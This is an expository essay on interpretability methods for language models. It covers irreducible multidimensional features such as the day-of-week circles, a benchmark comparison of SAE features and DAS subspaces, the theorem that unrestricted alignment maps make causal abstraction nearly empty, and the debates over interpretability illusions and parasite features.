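An SAE has one direction for each feature, but some features may need more. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

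- a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are.
- a and b are never active together, as with separate features for two breeds of dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, that are either independent or never active at the same time. Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close it comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, so a low value suggests independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a thin band around some line, so a high value suggests parts that are not active at the same time.

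In the tilted network, if B1 and B2 are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the four states of U and V form a tilted square. Rotating the square back by 20 degrees gives independent coordinates, so the pair is reducible, as we would hope. Rotating it another 45 degrees puts two of the points on each axis. Measured from the centre, these new coordinates are never active together, so they also meet the definition. The definition therefore shows that the pair can be split, but not whether to split it into B1 and B2 or into their sum and difference.

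If the seven days of the week are placed evenly around a circle, their coordinates are not independent under any rotation, because knowing one coordinate tells us a lot about the other. A thin band can hold at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the tilted square.

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped similar SAE directions. An SAE with two directions for a circle would need two active numbers to describe a point on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE tends instead to use many directions that each cover a small part of the circle, and grouping them recovers the plane. In OpenAI's GPT-2, this method found days, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score that combines both indices. Months fell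 to 105th when the indices were combined differently, so the ranking is somewhat fragile.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles, so a model can have a clear circle in its hidden states without being able to calculate with it.

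One intervention in Mistral and Llama moved the state at the day or month word to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire layer from another run. When the state in Mistral was moved to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

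This is good evidence that the circle is sufficient for the task, but weaker evidence of modularity, because averaging the rest of the state removes the other features instead of preserving them. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't refer to interventions.

A circle lies in a plane, so it contradicts only the version of the hypothesis that requires one direction per feature. The definitions count it differently. Geiger and colleagues' definition lets us set the two coordinates separately, even if the new state lies off the circle. Under the symmetry-based definition, the circle is one part, because moving forward a day rotates both coordinates. A non-linear map could also describe the circle with a single angle, so the feature is irreducible only relative to rotations and shifts.

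### Neurons, SAE features and trained subspaces

In their benchmark, MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared four kinds of linear feature on the same tasks: neurons, principal components, features from publicly released SAEs, and the subspaces that DAS finds. For the first three, they trained a mask to select which features to copy between runs. For comparison, they copied the whole hidden state. The table gives the IIA in Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

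| Variable | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) | 47 (72) |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 47 (53) |
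| Carry in two-digit addition | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest score in every row. Mueller and colleagues expected this because only DAS uses the hypothesised algorithm to build its features, not just to select them. They conclude that directions spread over several neurons are generally better units than single neurons. But DAS can also find parasite features, which pass the test by joining a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs, and these may account for part of its lead.

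The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since both use the same kind of mask. SAE features score lower in every row. For the position of the right answer, their best layer does worse than the best layer for the whole state. In Gemma-2 2B, SAE features beat neurons in the best layer for three variables, but only by one percentage point each.

These results show that sparsity and good reconstruction are not enough to make a feature match a variable in a given algorithm. They count against SAE features as units for these variables, which the researchers chose in advance, but the features may still be useful for discovering variables nobody has thought of.

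### Networks with non-linear codes

Mueller and colleagues consider the carry scores in Gemma-2 to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggest that the models may encode the carry non-linearly, if they have such a variable at all.

Some small networks use non-linear codes. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by scale, which the researchers call an onion representation. They had expected each position to have its own linear subspace.

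We could store the sequence 4, 9, 5 as the number 4.95, with each item at a tenth of the scale of the one before. Operations that set single digits form an intervention algebra, so the items are modular features under Geiger and colleagues' definition. But no linear coordinate contains only the second item. An onion representation stores vectors in this way instead of digits, and every direction in it likewise mixes several items.

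A definition that admits only linear features would therefore exclude features that these networks use. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The smallest networks may have learned the non-linear code because they had too little space for a linear one, and repeating a sequence is a much simpler task than predicting text. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 hidden units learned a separate subspace for each position, although Csordás and colleagues found that those codes were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms.

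More recent assessments support the same conclusion but do not settle how common such codes are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reviews the evidence for and against linearity in language models, and calls the strong claim, that all features are linear, universal, scalable and disentangled, "almost certainly false". But it accepts that directions approximate some features well, and that moving further along them often strengthens the effect over a useful range.

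To show that Llama-3.1 has a non-linear carry variable, researchers would need more flexible maps that score well on Llama-3.1 but fail on a network that has never learned to add.

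## Whether a definition that admits every invertible map is empty

A flexible enough map might score well on both networks, and we would learn nothing about addition from the score. Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that it is enough to match the system's states with the computation's, so that every step of the computation corresponds to a change in the system.

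### Rocks and automata

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this answer is much too weak, because almost any physical object satisfies it for any automaton. An automaton is a simple machine that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. Suppose one alternates between "on" and "off". A rock's atoms keep moving, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. If we record its state once a minute, we can therefore label the first and third states "on" and the second and fourth "off", and the rock then goes through the automaton's states in order. With different labels, it goes through the states of another automaton.

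David Chalmers replied that a computation has parts. The state of the equality circuit, for instance, is a list of seven values. As Geiger and colleagues describe his view, a physical system that implements a computation must have a separate part for each item in such a list, and these parts must affect one another as the items do. A rock fails this test because no part of it plays the role of B1. Changing such a part alone could change the part that plays the role of C.

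Causal abstraction makes this demand more exact. Demands of this kind block Putnam's argument only if we are strict about what counts as a part, although philosophers have generally presumed that they block it. The network that researchers trained on hierarchical equality doesn't implement the circuit if its parts are its neurons, but allowing the coordinates of any invertible map as parts gives us many more to choose from.

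### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that there are enough of these coordinates to fit any algorithm for the network's task. Every invertible recoding obeys the laws of an intervention algebra, so only the match with a chosen algorithm could still separate good features from bad ones. The theorem shows that, without limits on the map, this match is always available. It needs five assumptions:

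1. We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
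5. The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention. The algorithm must also give the right answers, but it can compute them in any way.

The equality circuit has only 16 inputs, so we can build such a map by hand for any network that solves the task and gives each input its own hidden state. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading A1 to A4 as binary digits, so that (1,1,0,0) is 12 and (1,0,0,0) is 8. We want one new coordinate for B1 and another for everything else. The map sends the hidden state of input n to (n, n).

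Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can find B1 from the first one with a lookup table. If we copy the first coordinate from the source, 8, into the base, 12, we get (8, 12). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. In the circuit, B1 would be 0, from the source, and B2 would be 1, from the base, so the output should be 0. We therefore choose an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network outputs 0.

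Of the 256 pairs of base and source inputs, 16 pair an input with itself and leave the network unchanged. We choose a hidden state in the same way for each of the other 240, which gives an IIA of 100 per cent.

The procedure does not depend on how the network solves the task. We can also apply it to a different algorithm, which computes the answer from a copy of A1, its only intermediate variable, and the other three inputs. Under this algorithm, copying from 8 into 12 places A1 = 1 in a run where A2 = 1 and the second pair matches, so the output should be 1. We keep the same coordinates but let (8, 12) stand for a hidden state that leads to 1 instead of 0.

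| Algorithm's variable | Value from source 8 | Predicted output for base 12 | Hidden state for (8, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, whether the first pair matches | 0 | 0 | any unused state that leads to 0 |
| Copy of A1 | 1 | 1 | any unused state that leads to 1 |

The general proof also has to show that infinitely many inputs won't use up the available hidden states. A network's output changes continuously with its hidden state, so if a state leads to an answer without a tie, every state in a small region around it leads to the same answer. Such a region contains more states than even an infinite list could hold. The inputs can be listed, and so can all the combinations that interchange interventions can create, so an unused state is always available.

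The proof then extends the map to all remaining hidden states while keeping it invertible. The proof goes one layer at a time, and the spare coordinates in each layer preserve the values of the algorithm's earlier variables.

In the circuit with D1 and D2, the inverse map made one comparison that the circuit didn't make. Here the inverse map provides the answer to every intervention that mixes two inputs. The network contributes only a distinct state for each input and at least one state for each answer.

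### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from actual inputs, either directly or through a run that itself includes such an intervention. It does not cover setting the first coordinate to 3.7, a value that no input produces. The theorem would therefore not apply to a definition that required a match for every possible value.

This limit doesn't help much in practice, because researchers who use DAS test only the kind of intervention the theorem covers. Geiger and colleagues also accept that the theorem applies to their account of what it takes to implement an algorithm.

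The second assumption is more interesting because some networks discard information. In the handmade network, the inputs (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,0,0) both set all four neurons of the first hidden layer to 0, so no map of its hidden layers can recover A1. If we copy the supposed A1 variable from each of these inputs into the base (1,0,0,0), the algorithm predicts two different answers, but the network ends up in the same state both times. The algorithm that copies A1 is therefore not an abstraction of this network, however flexible the map is.

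Such losses seem to be uncommon. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input its own hidden state. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state.

The third assumption can also fail, since some language models may have words in their vocabulary that they can never rank first. But earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite found that this is rare in practice.

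The definition is therefore not strictly empty, since it excludes networks that get the task wrong and algorithms that need information the network has discarded. But researchers usually study a network that can do the task and want to know how it does so. For that purpose the definition is practically empty, because it accepts every algorithm for the task except those that need missing information.

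### Learning the maps

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. The map we built by hand is a lookup table, and it doesn't specify how to map inputs outside the table. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. They therefore trained maps on one set of interventions and measured IIA on another.

They compared three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the search can only choose which neurons to copy. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the hidden state, as DAS usually does. A reversible network is a neural network designed to be exactly invertible, and it can compute more complicated functions when it has more layers or wider ones.

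The first task was a version of hierarchical equality in which each object is a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each and answered more than 99 per cent of inputs correctly. "Same" and "different" were about equally common, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms:

- one that compares each pair and then compares the results, like the circuit with B1 and B2
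- one whose only variable is whether the first pair matches
- one whose only variable is a copy of the first object.

For the two algorithms that use equality, orthogonal maps scored well in the earlier layers and much worse in the third. A researcher might conclude that the network holds these variables in its early layers and then merges them into an answer. With reversible networks, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, so a researcher could no longer use the score to tell where the variables were.

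Sutter and colleagues then applied the maps to a network with random weights. In the first layer, the best of five attempts with the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for the algorithm that compares both pairs, far above 50 per cent. As training went on, the IIA of simpler maps gradually rose to match that of the most complex one.

A network can fail a task and still score so well because these scores come from runs with an intervention. Combining coordinates from two different inputs generally gives a state that neither input produces, and the inverse map can send that state towards the right answer. Copying an input's coordinates into a run on that same input would change nothing, so the network would give its usual answer, right or wrong.

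Causal abstraction also requires the network to match the algorithm on runs without interventions. An untrained network doesn't, so it fails the definition and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The result counts against high interchange intervention accuracy as evidence. Checking accuracy without interventions would rule out an untrained network, but it would not help us choose between two algorithms for a network that solves the task.

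### An algorithm that the maps could not fit

For the algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause.

They first checked IIA on the training data, where a map can succeed by memorising. IIA was over 99 per cent with 1,000 training interventions but didn't exceed 55 per cent with 1.28 million, because the reversible network had the capacity to memorise the smaller set but not the larger one.

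The distances between hidden states may explain why this algorithm was so hard to fit. Sutter and colleagues measured how close the nearest hidden states were, separately for pairs of inputs that agree on both equality variables and pairs that don't.

| Layer | Smallest distance, same equality values | Smallest distance, different equality values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First hidden layer | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
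| Third hidden layer | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first in the input and about 45 times the first by the third hidden layer. The network has almost merged inputs that it can treat alike, though tiny differences remain. An unrestricted map can use these differences however small they are, but a trained map has to learn to magnify them.

An algorithm can therefore fail under a map with limited capacity because of something about the network. However, the limit came from the particular map chosen, and the algorithm might have passed with a larger one. Failed training is also weak evidence that no suitable map exists. For one untrained language model in the next set of experiments, the training loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who had stopped early would have reported a failure.

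### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues next used a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". If we call the first name A and the second B, this prompt has the order ABBA. If Juana gives the mango instead, the order is ABAB and the answer is "Kristi".

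The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the order is ABAB. The algorithm answers B if it is and A if it isn't. The test allows only the two names in the sentence as answers, so the chance level is again about 50 per cent.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Only the two larger models learn the task. With reversible networks as maps, all four reached perfect IIA when their weights were still random. The two smaller models also aligned with the algorithm after full training, though less accurately than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to separate.

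The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One-layer and two-layer versions reached perfect IIA only later. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the orthogonal map measures something real and the eight-layer map does not, but they say they cannot justify it formally. They also point out that orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

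The pattern was fairly stable across five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers found no good map for it, probably because they hadn't tuned the map's training enough.

### New names

The training and test data in these experiments shared names but no sentences, so a map could have learned something about each name instead of the order of names in general. To check this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set.

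Even the complex maps now failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the reversible network still reached perfect IIA, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. So the untrained model's high score seems to have depended on reusing names from the map's training data, while the trained model's score did not.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a flexible map can be informative, and it suggests that the test should include generalisation. But it comes from a single experiment on one model, one layer and one task. In the equality task, the untrained network scored over 80 per cent even though the test objects were freshly drawn lists of numbers. Those lists came from the same range as the training lists, which may have made them easier for the map than unfamiliar names.

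The new names also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, which is easier than distinguishing two algorithms for the same trained network.

### Two algorithms for one trained network

Sutter and colleagues address the harder job directly in another experiment. The task presents three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. P1, P2 and P3 stand for whether each pair matches. One algorithm computes "P1 and P2" and "P2 and P3", then answers yes if either is true. The other computes "P2" and "P1 or P3", then answers yes if both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

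Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. During training, they intervened on fixed groups of neurons in the second layer and trained each network to respond as its algorithm would. We therefore know which variables each network should contain, which we rarely know for a network that learned its own solution.

With identity and orthogonal maps, each network scored perfectly in that layer on the algorithm it had learned. On the other algorithm, the first network scored around 75 per cent and the second around 65 per cent. With reversible networks, these differences almost vanished, and both algorithms appeared to fit both networks.

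These scores come from test inputs that the map had not seen, so memorisation of particular cases can't explain them. A flexible map learned a rule that works on new inputs from the same distribution, but we still couldn't use it to tell which algorithm the researchers had trained into the network.

Interpretability researchers had a similar dispute about probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn to compute a concept itself. An alignment map can cause the same problem in intervention experiments, which were supposed to avoid it. The map acts on the hidden state both before and after the intervention, and can do some of the computing in either step.

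Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and more complex maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Once researchers go beyond linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a higher IIA.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond this method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) found that the field's own criteria don't guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. Several algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of it. Different circuits (subsets of a network's components) could also reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

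Finding several explanations that work shows that the criteria are permissive. This is a weaker result than the theorem, which shows that every explanation works and that the criteria are therefore nearly empty. Méloux and colleagues also question whether explanations need to be unique, since someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so.

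### What the defenders concede

Geiger and colleagues defend flexible maps on similar grounds. They accept the theorem and call it an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They agree that the maps it guarantees look gerrymandered, and that someone who wants to know how a network will behave on new inputs or after further training can't use just any map.

But they deny that the definition is wrong. They argue that a causal explanation has to tell us what would happen under various interventions, and a map that gives the right result for each intervention does this. If we feel that a network doesn't "really" run an algorithm, they say, we are judging how good the explanation is, which is a separate question from whether the network implements the algorithm.

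Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem with results that are usually welcomed. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer an internal structure from successful behaviour, and they don't restrict the mapping that reveals it either. Similarly, we could treat the proof by Sutter and colleagues as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm we choose.

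This recipe provides little control. To decide what (8, 12) should stand for, we worked out the answer from the algorithm and then looked for a hidden state that leads to it. Someone who can do this could produce the desired output without mentioning B1. The recipe also guarantees only the answer. A language model's hidden state may carry information that the model needs for the rest of its text, but the proof allows us to replace that state with any unused one that leads to the right next word.

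Geiger and colleagues offer some reassurance that the strange maps are hard to find, writing that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks reached perfect or nearly perfect scores with the other algorithms in the equality task and with the language models.

The more serious difficulty is with their plan to let experiments, not the definition, decide which features a network uses. In the task with three pairs, both algorithms passed when the researchers used flexible maps, even though the researchers knew which algorithm was right. Experiments can decide this only if something limits the maps or makes the test harder to pass.

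## Whether restricting features to linear ones is enough

Linearity is the most obvious limit on the maps. Orthogonal maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one in the three-pair task, but the researchers had trained those networks to keep each variable in its own group of neurons. In an ordinary network, many directions carry information about the input and many others affect the output, and a linear map can join a direction of the first kind to one of the second.

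### A direction made from two others

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) combines a "causally disconnected" direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" direction, which could change the output but stays constant on every input. Because the disconnected direction varies, an interchange intervention on the direction halfway between the two also changes the activation along the dormant direction.

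Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 2·h2 + h3.

Here h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Copied from the source | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
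| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the sum h1 + h2 changes from 1 to 5 while the difference h1 − h2 stays at 1. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, so this direction passes the test as well as h3 does.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, using the task of choosing between two names. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which name came first, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the answer. The MLP neurons in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part. The rest of the model receives only 768 weighted sums of these 3,072 neurons' values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. These dimensions form the null space of the MLP's output weights.

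DAS nevertheless found a direction for name order among these neurons. Copying the value along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, by 47 per cent on average. By contrast, copying the values of all 3,072 neurons slightly strengthened the preference. When the disconnected part of the direction was removed, the reduction fell to 14 per cent.

DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Copying that direction reduced the preference by 141 per cent, so the model usually switched to the other name. Removing the direction's disconnected part lowered the reduction only to 128 per cent.

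### Whether using the null space is a fault

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. The inputs determine which directions vary, and the later weights determine which directions have no effect (the null space). These two sets of directions need not be at right angles, so a good feature will usually lie partly in the null space.

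Wu and colleagues test h3 by removing the disconnected part of its direction. The output neuron depends only on the component along the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of h3's direction that lies along this one is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is disconnected. They calculate that intervening with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5, so by this test h3 would itself be an illusion.

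However, the calculation depends on the length of the vector. The connected part has a length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the gap larger. The state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5. The same happens with the direction between h1 and h2, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6. In this network, either both directions fail the test or both pass, which still supports the claim that the test can't distinguish them. The test may work better in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs instead of one.

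Wu and colleagues also question which copy of x is the real one. Write a for h1 + h2 and b for h1 − h2. The output is then

y = a − b + h3,

and on every ordinary run all three terms equal x. The network computes x − x + x. Copying h3 replaces the last x, and copying a replaces the first.

Makelov and colleagues accept that a rotation can swap the two roles in their small network. In GPT-2, the equivalent description would be that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the name order and always cancel each other out. They find this implausible because their results suggest that it would have to be true of every such layer between two components that communicate.

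The two groups also disagree about the evidence. Copying the direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2 per cent as a null result, and add that halving the log odds means little if the model barely prefers one name. But GPT-2 prefers the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 47 per cent reduction in the log odds would leave about 6 to 1, which is a real effect. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such effects together would change the answer.

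In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change which fact a model recalls. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may just return the source's answer. Neither experiment produced a false linear feature with a high IIA on new inputs.

### How gender can appear to control a verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false features that do reach high scores and don't need the null space. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. A copy of this model has one extra neuron, which is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the two models behave identically. The subject's gender doesn't control whether the verb is singular or plural in either model.

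A linear map can make the extra neuron appear to control the verb, as in this example with made-up numbers. Let g be the neuron's value and n the state's position along the direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". "The man" has g = −1 and n = −1, and "The woman" has g = 1 and n = −1. If we use g and m = n − 1.5g as the new coordinates, m is 0.5 for "The man". When we copy g from "The woman" and hold m at 0.5, n becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model continues with "are".

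The new coordinate still represents gender correctly. The false effect comes from what we hold fixed, as with s and e in the two-neuron example. If we hold n fixed instead of m, copying g has no effect.

Sutter and colleagues define discriminative and steering directions exactly. A direction is discriminative for a yes-or-no property if, for some positive threshold, every state with the property lies above the threshold along that direction and every other state lies below its negative. A direction is a steering direction if, for some positive threshold, the network behaves one way whenever the state is above the threshold and another way whenever the state is below its negative.

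An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move states along a causally independent steering direction. The network then appears to implement an algorithm that links the two directions.

The definition relies on the words "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues use informally. They call a precise definition "non-trivial" and offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient:

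- Data-level independence: the directions concern distinct and causally unrelated properties of the training data, so a competent model should process them separately.
- Subspace-level independence: moving the state along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

### When a linear map can make the connection

In the example, each unit of difference in g moved n by 1.5. Call this number the gain. It has to be large enough for a source of the other gender to push the state past the steering threshold, but small enough that swapping one masculine source for another doesn't. The requirement is

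(M + S) ÷ 2D < gain < E ÷ R.

D is the threshold for discriminating, and S is the threshold for steering. M is the farthest that any ordinary state lies from 0 along the steering direction, and E is the smallest gap between any such distance and S. R is the greatest spread within one class along the discriminative direction.

Suppose g lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, n is always −1, and S is 0.5. Then D is 0.9, R is 0.2, M is 1 and E is 0.5, so any gain between 0.83 and 2.5 works. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever some gain satisfies both limits and the two directions aren't parallel. The proof doesn't depend on whether the network ever uses one direction to set the other.

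The paper's theorem also requires the network to already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs, an assumption the paper doesn't list. Suppose the algorithm gives feminine subjects plural verbs. If the base and the source are both "The woman", the intervention changes nothing and the model still answers "is", but the algorithm predicts "are". The assumption fails for this verb agreement algorithm, though it holds for an addition algorithm in a model that can add.

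Rotations are safer but not immune. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so nobody can adjust the gain. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can still find a parasite feature if D is greater than M + S and the spreads within each class are small enough. In the example, D is too small. Copying the direction halfway between g and n from "The woman" into "The man" gives g = 0 and n = 0, which is on the boundary. If the extra neuron were −3 and 3 instead, n would become 2 and the verb would change. (The paper's proof uses the difference between the two directions, which moves the output the wrong way, but their sum works.)

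### Agreement, addition and sentiment

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole hidden state and then apply an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates.

They first trained maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 others for testing. Because many verbs could follow each subject, they measured the change in the log odds of plural and singular verbs instead of IIA. The new maps had strong effects across layers, and rotations had weaker ones.

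In Qwen2-1.5B, the score in the best layer was 2.83 with the new maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with 2.53 against 2.46. A score of 2.5 means the odds changed by a factor of about 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium also found parasite features.

This result alone would do little harm, because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. The addition result is more worrying, because Mueller and colleagues had proposed the carry as a plausible variable, and rotations had matched it poorly in Llama-3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues trained the new maps on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested them on 1,000 others. The maps matched the carry algorithm well, and best in layer 20. A researcher who looked only at the score could have claimed to have discovered the carry variable.

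Sutter and colleagues treated the map's two coordinates as a plane, moved randomly chosen sums to points across it, and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate clusters along one diagonal. But both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, so a sum without a carry kept its answer even when given the coordinates of a sum with one. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved a sum along the other diagonal.

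In contrast, when the same kind of map was trained on a real feature (whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines the verb), each cluster lay inside the region for its own output.

Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane from the hidden state. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent, give or take 0.13. The model hardly needs this plane to add, although the researchers acknowledge that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

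Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to use the carry to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. The maps reached an IIA of at least 96.6 per cent for every amount. Sutter and colleagues take this as a further sign that the original feature was a parasite. It is weaker evidence than the plane, because a map could presumably also link these other amounts to a carry direction that the model does use. But it shows that the high score for 10 is little evidence that the model uses the original feature.

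The last task used reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about sentiment. In Llama-3.1 8B, a map made the subject's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". Copying the topic made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test had appeared in training. Testing on new words therefore did not rule out this parasite feature, although testing on new names had ruled out the flexible maps on an untrained model. The match was imperfect, though, because copying from a source with the same topic also shifted the answer.

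### What the feature lacks

Makelov and colleagues described directions that combine a discriminative direction in the null space with a dormant steering direction. A parasite feature doesn't need either property. The model may use the discriminative direction for another task, and in the thought experiment it uses the steering direction whenever it selects a verb. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier cases as a special kind of parasite feature. The defence of the null space by Wu and colleagues doesn't answer the objection to parasite features, which is that the model itself never uses the discriminative direction to control the steering direction.

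A parasite feature satisfies much of what the earlier definitions require. The map is linear and invertible, so a researcher can set g and m separately, in either order. The intervention also predicts outputs, including for new inputs. But the network contains no link between what sets the feature and what the feature affects.

With gender and number as the separate factors, the symmetry-based definition counts g and n as disentangled, but it does reject the thought experiment's coordinates g and m. Changing a subject from masculine to feminine changes g but not n, so it also changes m = n − 1.5g. This answer assumes we already know the factors. It also counts g as a feature and doesn't reveal that the network never uses it.

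The missing link between gender and the verb may not be an objective fact about the network. In terms of g and m, the direction that controls the verb is n = m + 1.5g, so the verb depends on gender. On ordinary runs, gender also changes m by the opposite amount, and the two effects cancel. A defender of flexible maps could say that the network uses gender twice and the intervention reveals one of these uses, as with x − x + x.

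The best answer is that this description needs a coincidence. The number 1.5 appears both in the mechanism for m and in the way the verb depends on g, and the effects cancel only because the two match. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, this is a reason to prefer g and n. But Geiger and colleagues treat whether one description is better than another as a separate question from whether a network implements an algorithm.

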